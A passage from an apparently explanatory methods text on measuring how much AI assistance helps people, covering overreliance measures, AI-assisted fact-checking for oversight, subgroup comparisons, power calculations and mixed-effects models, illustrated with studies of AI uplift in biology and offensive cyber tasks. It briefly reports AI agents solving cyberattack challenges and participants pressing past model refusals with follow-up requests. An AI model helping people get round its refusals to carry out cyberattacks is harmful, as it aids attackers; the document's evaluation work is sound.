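- An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 50 times would use it on 50 of the 70 questions and get 45 + 2 + 24 = 71 right.

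The real person loses 87 − 71 = 16 correct answers by following the AI too rarely, and another 71 − 50 = 21 by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide both by the most that anyone could gain over the better of the AI alone and the person alone, here 87 − 69 = 18. Telling people how accurate the AI is may reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires helping them judge individual answers.

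Accepting wrong advice is not always bad judgement. In the example, the ideal decision-maker accepts seven wrong answers because the AI was likely to be right on each of those questions.

### Where the measures break down

The more accurate an AI is, the fewer chances each person has to overrely on it, and the harder it is to tell which individuals do. Suppose each participant answers 20 questions, the AI is right on 90% of them, and people's first answers are right 60% of the time. Relative self-reliance counts only questions where the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. Each person would have 1.2 of these on average, and about 16% of people would have none. Someone with exactly one would score either 0% or 100%, whatever their habits. Researchers can pool everyone's answers to estimate a group's rate, but they can't reliably classify individuals as overreliers.

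Researchers can include more items that the AI gets wrong, but they then measure the uplift from a less accurate AI. In the hotel review experiment, the AI was 86% accurate overall but wrong on eight of the 16 reviews each person judged. Among people who saw its advice without explanations, accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after. If their first answers were equally accurate on the reviews the AI got right and those it got wrong, the same switching rates would have raised accuracy by about nine points with an AI that was right 86% of the time. This estimate also assumes that people would not have trusted more accurate advice more.

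The measures also cover different questions for different people. Relative AI reliance includes only questions a person first got wrong. Experts mostly miss hard questions, while novices also miss easy ones. Suppose everybody accepts correct advice on 40% of hard questions and 80% of easy ones. An expert who first gets ten hard questions wrong has a relative AI reliance of 40%. A novice who gets the same ten wrong, plus 30 easy ones, has a rate of 70%. The novice seems much better at using AI, though the two are equally likely to accept correct advice on any given question. A fair comparison has to use the same questions or adjust for their difficulty.

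Asking people for a first answer may itself change how much they rely on the AI's advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The design may therefore underestimate overreliance in ordinary use, where the AI's answer often comes first. Researchers can avoid this by giving advice to one group and not to another, but then they can't tell whose minds the advice changed.

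Reliance is also harder to measure with chat assistants because there may be no single piece of advice to follow or reject. Two people who ask about the same problem can get different answers, one answer can mix true and false statements, and some people never ask. If researchers label an item by whether the AI was right in a particular conversation, the label depends partly on how well the user asked, and the control group has no conversations to label. A label based on the AI's usual answer applies equally to both groups, but it may not match what a given user saw.

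### Fact-checking with different kinds of assistance

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which kinds of AI assistance help people judge whether AI-written sentences are accurate. This is a small-scale version of what they call amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI. They built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people without assistance were right 75.1% of the time.

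The main experiment used 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence, and the model was right on only 60.5% of them. Raters were split into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine each saw a different part or arrangement of the model's output. No rater gave an initial answer before seeing the output, so the researchers compared the groups' accuracy on sentences the model got right and on sentences it got wrong.

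They used a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model for right-or-wrong outcomes that also allows for differences in baseline accuracy between people. For a single form of assistance, it is

log-odds of a correct rating = β₀ + β₁C + β₂R + β₃(C × R) + u.

C is 1 for raters with assistance and 0 for those without it. R is 1 if the model's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The random intercept u lets raters differ in baseline accuracy. With these codes, β₁ is the effect of assistance when the model is wrong, and β₁ + β₃ is its effect when the model is right. The interaction β₃ is the difference between the two effects. The actual regression had a separate β₁ and β₃ for each of the nine forms of assistance.

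Three forms significantly lowered accuracy when the model was wrong. The odds ratios below are the exponentials of the reported coefficients.

| What raters saw | Coefficient when the model was wrong (β₁) | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | −0.768 | 0.46 | < 0.001 |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | −0.636 | 0.53 | < 0.001 |
| Verdict and confidence | −0.356 | 0.70 | 0.042 |

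For a rater who would be right 61.5% of the time without assistance, which was the average when the model was wrong, an odds ratio of 0.46 means a fall to about 43%. When the model was right, the same assistance raised average accuracy from 71.3% to 86%. The decomposition at the start of this section shows how these effects nearly cancel out:

0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 18.5 ≈ 8.9 − 7.3 = +1.6 points.

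This is close to the reported overall difference of 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A study that reported only the average would have found little effect from assistance that changed people's accuracy by 15 to 20 points in each direction.

Showing only search results and selected evidence worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. This may be because the evidence can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. If so, the meaning of overreliance is also less clear here, because the researchers labelled each sentence by the final verdict and did not check every piece of evidence behind it.

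The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is much better established than the benefit of showing evidence alone. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group, and the overall benefit of evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The p-values are also probably somewhat too small, because the regression had no term for differences in difficulty between sentences, the model was wrong on only about 110 sentences, and many raters judged the same ones.

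The benefit also disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more practised pool of raters. These raters were 74.1% accurate on the same 280 sentences without assistance. Seeing evidence alone made no significant difference, while seeing the full output with confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. In a separate experiment, paying raters for accuracy did not prevent overreliance either.

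People rated the full set of sentences less accurately than the model, but their ratings were still useful when the model's confidence was low. Jain and colleagues replaced the model's rating in those cases with the majority rating of several people who had evidence, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3%. They chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

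### Showing people the AI's two best answers

A later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested a wider range of tasks, including reading long texts, answering science questions and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI. It showed people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each, and compared these people with others who had not seen the suggestions. The comparison used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model's own answer, taken as the most common one in 20 attempts, was right on 46 questions and wrong on 76.

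| Model's own answer | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Followed a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points | 5.8 to 29.0 | 77% |
| Wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points | −2.2 to 12.7 | 61% |

The overall uplift of 9.9 points is the average of the two differences, weighted by the number of questions. About two thirds of it came from questions that the model got right. Xu and colleagues see the pattern as evidence of overreliance, since people usually followed the model even when it was wrong and gained no clear benefit on those questions.

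The evidence is weaker than it looks. When the model was wrong, people who saw its suggestions did no worse on average than the group without them. Xu and colleagues also tested the two kinds of question separately and did not test whether the effects differed. The two gains differ by 12.1 points, and the reported intervals imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 26 for that difference, so the suggestions may have helped about equally in both cases.

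The adoption figures have a similar problem. People followed a suggestion more often when the model was right, but without answers given before seeing the suggestion, we can't tell how many would have given the same answer anyway. On questions the model got right, people gave correct answers 43.5% of the time even without suggestions.

On questions the model got wrong, people who followed a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, and those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. This does not show that following the model made people less accurate, because they were not randomly assigned to follow or reject it, and people probably reject suggestions more often when they know the subject or find the question easy. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance. Since people who followed a suggestion were sometimes right, some suggestions must have been correct,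 presumably because the model's second answer was right when its usual answer was wrong.

People in the group without suggestions could still use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. The 9.9 points are therefore the effect of the suggestions on top of whatever AI people already used.

People had little room to improve on the model in this study. On the main test set of 952 questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of unassisted people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have scored about 78%. The best rule the researchers found for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, scored 69.3%. This was partly because, on tasks involving deception, the model was about as confident when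 it was wrong as when it was right.

### Novices who scored less than the AI

People can also lose much of the benefit of AI by failing to use its correct answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with either several AI models or only the internet. In one cohort, ten people without a science or engineering background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and not. In the other cohort, 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and most did only one task.

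Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, although the paper describes it as being 4.16 times more accurate. Adjusted accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The average benefit was large, but AI did not clearly help on every task. On one long task, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key published paper for that task in advance, which may have left the AI with little to add.

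AI alone often scored higher than novices who used it. On a multiple-choice test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices with AI about matched the average model on a test about pathogens, at 41.3% and 41.1%. They did better than AI alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model. But a few participants found some of these questions in full online, so the advantage may not come from combining human and AI abilities.

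In principle, the novices would have done better by deferring more, at least on the tests where AI alone did much better. On the molecular biology test, a novice who submitted the AI's answers unchanged would have gained about 24 points if those answers were as good as the ones the model gave when tested alone. Zhang and colleagues also report that novices who deferred more tended to perform better. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers, and a novice who checks a correct answer without understanding it may reject it.

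But the association between deference and performance doesn't show that deference caused the better scores. People may defer more when the AI gives a clear and correct answer, or those who defer may be better at asking questions. The gap between novices and AI alone may not come from rejected advice either. The researchers tested the models with standard prompts that contained the whole question, whereas novices chose their own models and prompts and may have got worse answers. If so, asking better questions would have helped them more than trusting the answers more. Comparing novices with the best model on each test also sets a high standard, since a novice doesn't know in advance which model that will be.

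A trial could test whether people score poorly because they change the AI's answer or because they write poor prompts. It would show all participants the same AI answer and randomly tell some of them to submit it unchanged. If the rest scored lower, their changes would have made the answer worse. If both groups scored well but other people who wrote their own prompts did not, the problem would be the prompts.

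Deferring more to the AI helps only if the AI alone does better than the person does by combining its answers with their own knowledge. In the example at the start of this section, accepting every answer would raise the score from 74% to 80% with the more accurate AI, but lower it from 57.5% to 50% with the less accurate one. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI outperforms people and they cannot detect any of its errors, they get the best average score by always following it. This rule is based only on average accuracy, so it is a poor one if the AI's mistakes are especially harmful, or if the person's job is to catch them, as in the fact-checking study. Measuring whether people who defer to AI gradually lose the skill to do the task themselves requires a later test without AI.

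### Agreement with an accurate AI

A person can agree with an accurate AI most of the time without using good judgement. If an AI is right on 95% of items, someone who approves every answer without reading it will also be right on 95%. Their relative AI reliance will be 100% and their relative self-reliance zero. They will look like an excellent user of AI if measured by average score or by how much correct advice they accept. Only the 5% of items on which the AI is wrong can distinguish them from someone who checks each answer before accepting it.

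Agreement between a person and an AI does not show that the AI influenced the person. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The two will agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the doctor never sees the AI's answers. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four studies of diagnosis with AI. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably between the studies. In the study of MRI scans, practitioners tended to stick to their first judgements, which limited how much the AI could help them.

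## Comparing uplift between groups of users

A trial cannot measure the effect of AI assistance on each person, but it can estimate the average effect separately for novices and experts, or for any other groups that researchers identify before it starts. If those averages differ, uplift is unequal. Such a difference is much harder to establish than an overall effect, and several common mistakes make groups appear to differ when they do not.

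### The interaction term

Let AI be 1 for people with access and 0 for the control group, and let G be 1 for novices and 0 for experts. The standard model for a score Y is

Y = b0 + b1·AI + b2·G + b3·AI·G + error.

The table shows what each coefficient means, using invented average scores.

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (G = 0) | b0 = 70 | b0 + b1 = 74 | b1 = 4 |
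| Novices (G = 1) | b0 + b2 = 40 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 = 52 | b1 + b3 = 12 |

Without AI, novices score 30 points lower than experts, so b2 is −30. Novices gain 8 points more from AI than experts do, so the interaction b3 is 8. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking regression has the same form, except that its second variable describes the AI's verdict instead of the person.

Once the model contains an interaction, b1 is the effect for experts alone, not the overall effect. A researcher who set G to 1 for experts instead would get b1 = 12 and b3 = −8 from the same data. If the two groups are equally large, the overall effect is eight points with either coding.

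G can also be a pre-test score, in which case b3 is the change in the effect for each extra point. Using the full score is usually better than dividing people at the median. If pre-test scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with them, a median split loses as much information about the interaction as discarding 36% of the participants. But a straight line will miss a pattern in which people in the middle gain most, so plotting the data is also worthwhile.

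### Significant in one group but not in the other

To show that AI helps one group more than another, researchers need to test the difference between the two groups' gains. Sometimes they instead test each group separately, find that only one result is significant, and conclude that AI helps that group more. Suppose novices gain 10 points and experts gain 6, each with a standard error of 4.5. The p-values are 0.03 for novices and 0.18 for experts, but the difference of 4 points has a standard error of √(4.5² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.4 and a p-value of 0.53.

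A significant effect in only one group doesn't show that AI helped the two groups differently. Even if AI helped both equally and each separate test had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, exactly one test would be significant in 32% of trials (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If each test had a 50% chance, this would happen in half of trials.

Testing each group separately can also miss a difference between them. Suppose one group gains 8 points and the other loses 8, each with a standard error of 5. Neither effect is significant (p = 0.11), but the 16-point difference between them is (p = 0.02). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore tells researchers to test interactions rather than rely on separate tests within subgroups.

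### Why groups must be formed before people get AI

Random assignment makes novices with AI comparable to novices without it, unless AI affects who counts as a novice. Suppose half the participants would score 40 without AI and half would score 70, and that AI raises the weaker half to 70 and leaves the stronger half unchanged. If a researcher defines novices as people who score below 60 during the trial, the AI group will have no novices to compare with those in the control group. Everyone else will average 70 both with and without AI, so the analysis will miss the weaker half's 30-point gain.

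The same problem affects groups defined by the number of messages people sent to the AI, how often they accepted its advice, or whether they finished the task. Heavy users may be enthusiastic or struggling, and nobody knows which members of the control group would have been heavy users.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that AI-assisted teams in a hacking competition had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. It is hard to tell from this whether AI helps less skilled people more, because the tiers appear to come from rankings in the competition itself, and AI may have helped some teams reach the top. Teams were also not randomly assigned to use AI. The analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams, so if the top 5% was taken separately from each group, it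 included only six AI-assisted teams.

The ratio would also tend to be smaller among the best teams even if the benefit of AI did not depend on skill. Only 46% of the human-only teams solved anything, so the overall comparison divides by a low number. The best human teams solved many of the 36 challenges, which left much less room for a large ratio.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a trial has N participants, half of them with AI, and that scores have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The overall effect is a difference between two means, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error is

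√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

If the participants consist of equal numbers of novices and experts, the difference between the groups' effects involves four means, each based on N/4 people. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so it takes four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect. Detecting a difference half the size of the overall effect takes sixteen times as many, because the standard error has to be halved again.

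A trial needs about 196 people for an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference in uplift between two groups, it needs about 785 people, or about 3,140 if the difference is 0.2 standard deviations.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the rule that detecting an interaction, here a difference in uplift between two groups, takes four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. This is right only if the interaction is as large as the overall effect. With an average gain of 12 points, one group would have to gain 18 points and the other 6. If they gained 15 and 9, a difference that would still matter to most people making decisions about AI, the study would need sixteen times the sample needed to detect the overall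 effect.

Larger differences between groups take fewer participants to detect. If one group gained 24 points and the other nothing, the difference would be twice the average effect, and the trial would need no more people than it needs to detect that average. If AI helps one group and harms the other, the difference can be easier to detect than the average effect. This is how the Kenyan business trial could find a significant difference between stronger and weaker owners with 640 people, although its average effect was close to zero.

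Groups of unequal size make the comparison less precise. If novices are only 20% of the sample, the trial needs 56% more people to reach the same precision as it would with equal groups. It often makes sense to recruit more of the rarer group and correct for its overrepresentation in the analysis.

Few uplift studies are large enough to compare groups of users reliably. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with samples ranging from 8 to 153 people. Even with 153 people, the difference in uplift between two equally sized groups would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 153-person trial, which included the cell-culture task, found no significant differences between subgroups, but it could easily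 have missed moderate ones.

### RAND's trial of novices and technical participants

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned the study from the research organisation RAND, and the trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were either novices or "technical", and some of the technical group had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had none.

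Participants attempted three attack chains, which are simulated attacks made up of a series of questions. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so uplift on them was close to zero in both groups. This result provides little evidence about which group would gain more from AI on a task that some people could finish.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues report limited evidence that novices gain more, and their uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

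The uncertainty in the 13-point gap depends on the size of the two groups and on their success rates. Suppose the groups were equally large, so that each combination of skill and access contained about 39 people, and that everyone attempted the easiest chain. Suppose also that novices went from 20% to 38% and technical participants from 50% to 55%. These rates are invented to match the reported gains. The standard error of the gap would be

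√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 39] ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −17 to 43 points. The data would then be compatible with novices gaining far more than technical participants, or considerably less. If nobody in either group had succeeded without AI, the estimate would be about as precise as it could be with groups of this size, but the interval would still run from about −1 to 27 points. Under the first set of assumptions, a trial would need over 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points.

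Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These results were not significant either, and they cover only people who finished, a group determined after some participants had been given AI. If AI lets some people finish who would otherwise have failed, those who finish with AI are not comparable to those who finish without it. The additional finishers may well be slower, in which case the figures understate how much AI speeds up people who would have finished anyway.

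Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This is plausible, but it would complicate comparisons on later questions. If AI gets more weak novices past the first question, those who reach the second question with AI will be weaker on average than those who reach it without AI. Comparing only the people who got that far could then show little uplift even if AI was still helping them.

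The estimates also apply to models with safeguards in place. Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. If refusals affected novices and technical participants differently, they would account for part of any gap between the two groups.

### Points, ratios and odds

Which group gains more can depend on the scale used to measure the gain, as the earlier example of novices and experts showed. The table below shows what happens if AI doubles the odds of success in three groups.

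| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 1.90 | 2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 1.33 | 2 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 1.05 | 2 |

Logistic regression works with odds, so it would show no interaction here. A linear regression on the same data would show the middle group gaining almost four times as much as the others in percentage points, and both results are correct. Equal gains in percentage points can also correspond to different odds ratios. A rise from 5% to 15% is an odds ratio of about 3.4, while a rise from 50% to 60% is an odds ratio of 1.5.

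In the RAND trial, technical participants could have gained fewer percentage points than novices only because most of them already succeeded without help. If novices had gone from 40% to 58% and technical participants from 90% to 95%, the gains would be the reported 18 and 5 points, but the odds ratio would be about 2.1 in both groups.

Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many more people will succeed. If 1,000 people in each group in the table got AI, 167 more would succeed in the middle group and about 45 more in each of the others. Odds ratios may help predict the effect in a population with a different starting rate, but only if they are similar across groups. Test scores pose a similar problem near the maximum, since someone who would score 95 out of 100 without AI can gain at most five points. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the data.

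### Groups based on a noisy test

When researchers group people by a pre-test, some people land in the bottom group because they had a bad day. They will tend to score higher next time even if nothing has changed, and people in the top group will tend to score lower. This regression to the mean can make an AI tool appear to help weaker users and harm stronger ones.

Suppose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and the test has a reliability of 0.6, which means that 60% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people. If everybody uses AI on a second test and it has no effect, the bottom half from the first test will still rise from an average of about 34 to about 40, and the top half will fall from about 66 to about 60. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show the bottom half gaining about 13 points relative to the top half.

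A randomised control group solves the problem of regression to the mean, because its members regress too. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, people answered questions, stated their confidence, and could then revise their answers. The control group could also revise, but without seeing the AI's answers. Sun and colleagues compared the effect of AI on answers that people were more or less sure of, and any tendency for unusually low confidence to recover by itself was present in both conditions.

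The same problem can occur in a crossover design. If researchers group people by their score without AI, then subtract that same score from their score with AI, people who were unlucky on the test without AI will seem weaker, and more helped by AI, than they are. The numbers above would also apply here. Grouping people by a separate pre-test score avoids this.

Even in a sound trial, a noisy pre-test makes real differences between groups look smaller, because it puts some strong people in the weak group and some weak people in the strong group. If the pre-test has a reliability of 0.6, a median split would show about 77% of the gap that a perfect test would, assuming bell-shaped scores and an effect that changes steadily with skill. A true gap of 13 points would appear as about 10. A longer or better pre-test may therefore be a cheaper way to detect a difference than recruiting more people.

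### Searching for differences

Researchers could compare uplift by age, education, job, experience with chatbots and many other characteristics. If AI affects everybody equally, 10 independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 tests, the chance is 64%. Testing four characteristics on three outcomes takes 12 tests, and trying each on two scales takes 24, although these tests are not independent.

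The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10 tests and a 5% significance level, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, but a trial then needs about 70% more people to have the same chance of detecting a given difference. A less strict approach, suited to finding ideas to test later, limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

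Small trials also exaggerate the differences they find. With a standard error of 15 points, as assumed above for the RAND trial, an estimated gap has to be at least about 30 points to be significant. If the true gap were 13 points, any significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true size.

Researchers who pre-register a study publish their plan before collecting data, so readers can see how many comparisons were planned. For a comparison between groups, a useful plan includes the characteristic that defines the groups, any cut-off, the outcome, the scale, the test and the smallest difference the trial could detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to separate planned comparisons from exploratory ones and to explain any departures from the plan. It also proposes a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims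 about the effects of AI. Under the assumptions used above, detecting a 13-point gap at that level would take about 2,800 people.

When researchers do not know in advance which characteristics to compare, they can search for them with causal forests (Wager and Athey, 2018). The algorithm builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the sample. In each tree, it splits people into two groups, choosing the characteristic and cut-off that make the effect of AI differ most between the groups, then splits those groups in the same way. Each final group, or leaf, gives an estimate of the effect for people like those in it, and the forest averages these estimates across trees.

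An algorithm that looks for the largest differences will find some by chance. Suppose AI affects everyone equally and researchers test 20 unrelated yes/no characteristics, each of which splits the sample in half. The largest gap will typically be about 2.1 standard errors, or 32 points in a trial as imprecise as the one above. Sample splitting (or "honesty") reduces this bias by using some people's data to choose the groups and other people's data to estimate the effects. In this example, the gap would average zero in the data that were not used to find it.

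Splitting the sample leaves fewer people for each stage. In a trial of 157 people, about 78 would be left to estimate the effects. If a tree divided them into four leaves, each would have about ten people with AI and ten without. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of each leaf's estimated effect would be about 22 percentage points. Averaging many trees helps, but they all use the same 157 people. The smaller sample may also make the algorithm miss real differences. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) examines when splitting helps and when it hurts.

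A forest does not remove the other problems with comparing groups. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, used forests to look for differences in one comparison of 644 people. Some characteristics, such as age, education and attitudes to AI, came from before the experiment. Others, such as the share of AI suggestions that people accepted, were recorded while they used the tool, so the version they received may have influenced these characteristics. The paper labels the results exploratory and warns that the bands on its graphs are not confidence intervals for individual effects, since a forest estimates only averages among people with similar recorded characteristics.

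### Applying the results to another population

If uplift differs between groups, the average effect depends on who takes part. Researchers can recalculate it for another population by weighting each group's effect by its share of that population:

average effect = (share of novices × effect for novices) + (share of technical people × effect for technical people).

With the RAND estimates of 18 points for novices and 5 for non-novices, a population with 20% novices would have an average effect of 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6 points. With 80% novices, the average would be 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 5 = 15.4 points. Under the earlier assumptions about group sizes and success rates, the 95% confidence intervals would be about −10 to 26 points for the first population and −1 to 32 for the second, so it is unclear whether the two populations differ.

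The calculation assumes that novices in the new population would gain as much on average as novices in the trial, and likewise for technical people. This assumption can fail if the populations differ in something else that affects uplift. For example, if AI helped novices in the trial partly by motivating them to continue, it might help less in a population of attackers who are already determined. It might help more if those attackers had spent months learning to use the models. Researchers can also divide people by motivation and AI skill, but each group then becomes smaller, and the trial must include people from every group that matters.

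The task, the AI system, the control condition and the share of people who use the AI must also be similar enough for the effects to carry over. Averaging effects across groups works for differences in percentage points or mean scores, but generally not for odds ratios. To use odds ratios, researchers would have to apply each group's odds ratio to its success rate without AI, convert the results to success rates with AI, and average those rates.

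### When the AI changes

RAND's results were soon out of date. In June 2026, a month after the trial was published, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer models had solved all of its challenges. Sperisen and colleagues ran Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Each challenge took less than an hour, and together they cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a human did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding. In the trial, people had eight hours and chatbots from 2025, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges.

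Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while an older one failed every time.

Neither result is an estimate of uplift, because neither study compared people with and without AI. But Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve the RAND challenges. If they are right, each group's uplift equals its failure rate without AI. With the invented rates used earlier for the easiest chain, novices would gain 80 points and technical participants 50, a gap of 30 points instead of 13. On the harder chains, where almost nobody succeeded without AI, both groups would gain nearly 100 points and the gap would almost disappear.

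The characteristic that predicts uplift may change too. Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical people may still find installing and running Claude Code daunting, though chatbots can help them do it. If this is the main remaining obstacle, a new trial should measure whether people can set up the tool as well as how much they know about cybersecurity.

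## Mixed-effects regression for people and tasks

In many uplift studies, each participant attempts several tasks and each task goes to several participants. The results are then not independent, because a strong participant does well on most tasks and most participants do poorly on a hard task. An analysis that treats the results as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Suppose 100 people answer 20 questions each, and half of the people use AI. If lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variation in answers, the variance of the estimated average effect is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be with 2,000 independent answers. The trial is about as informative as one in which 417 people answer one question each.

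The number of tasks matters for a similar reason. If AI helps a lot on some tasks and not at all on others, a trial with thousands of people and five tasks can measure the effect on those five precisely but gives only a rough idea of the effect on others. Mixed-effects regression deals with both problems by including terms for each person and each task.

### The model term by term

For an outcome of success or failure, the full model is

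logit P(success) = b0 + b1·AI + person intercept + person slope·AI + task intercept + task slope·AI.

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and AI is 1 for an attempt with AI and 0 for an attempt without it. The coefficients b0 and b1 are the same for the whole study. The other four terms are random effects, meaning each person or task has its own value. Analysts usually assume these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The table gives invented values for one person and one task.

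| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Log-odds of success for an average person on an average task without AI | 0 |
| b1 | Effect of AI for an average person on an average task | 0.5 |
| Person intercept | How much better or worse this person does without AI | +1.0 |
| Person slope | How much more or less this person gains from AI | −0.8 |
| Task intercept | How much easier or harder this task is without AI | −0.5 |
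| Task slope | How much more or less AI helps on this task | +0.2 |

Without AI, this person's log-odds of success on this task are 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, a probability of 62%. With AI, they are 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4, or 60%. AI therefore makes this person slightly worse at the task, even though it helps the average person and helps more than usual on this task.

On an average task, the effect of AI on this person is b1 plus the person slope, or −0.3. This is a tendency over many tasks, so even a perfect estimate would not show how AI affected the person's result on any one attempt. The model also estimates the correlation between person intercepts and slopes. If this correlation is negative, people who do worse without AI tend to gain more from AI on the log-odds scale.

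### Why a random intercept is not enough

Many studies include a random intercept for each person but no random slope. This model allows people to differ in skill but assumes that AI changes everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so it does not measure unequal uplift. Its predicted gains in percentage points still vary with people's starting success rates, as in the earlier table where AI doubled everyone's odds, but this does not mean that some people respond better to AI. The model also can't show that AI harms anyone when b1 is positive. If the effect were 1.3 for half the population and −0.3 for the other half, the model would estimate a single effect of around 0.5 for everybody.

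Leaving out the slopes can also make the average effect look too precise. Suppose 50 people each answer 20 questions with AI and 20 without it, success rates are near 50%, and people's effects have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of b1 should be about 0.14. A model that assumes equal effects would give about 0.09, because it leaves out the chance that these 50 people respond to AI unusually well or badly.

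### Partial pooling

One person's own answers give a noisy estimate of what AI does for that person. A mixed-effects model improves this estimate by combining it with the average for everyone, which statisticians call partial pooling. The weight on the person's own result is

weight = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the effect between people and s is the standard error of this person's own result.

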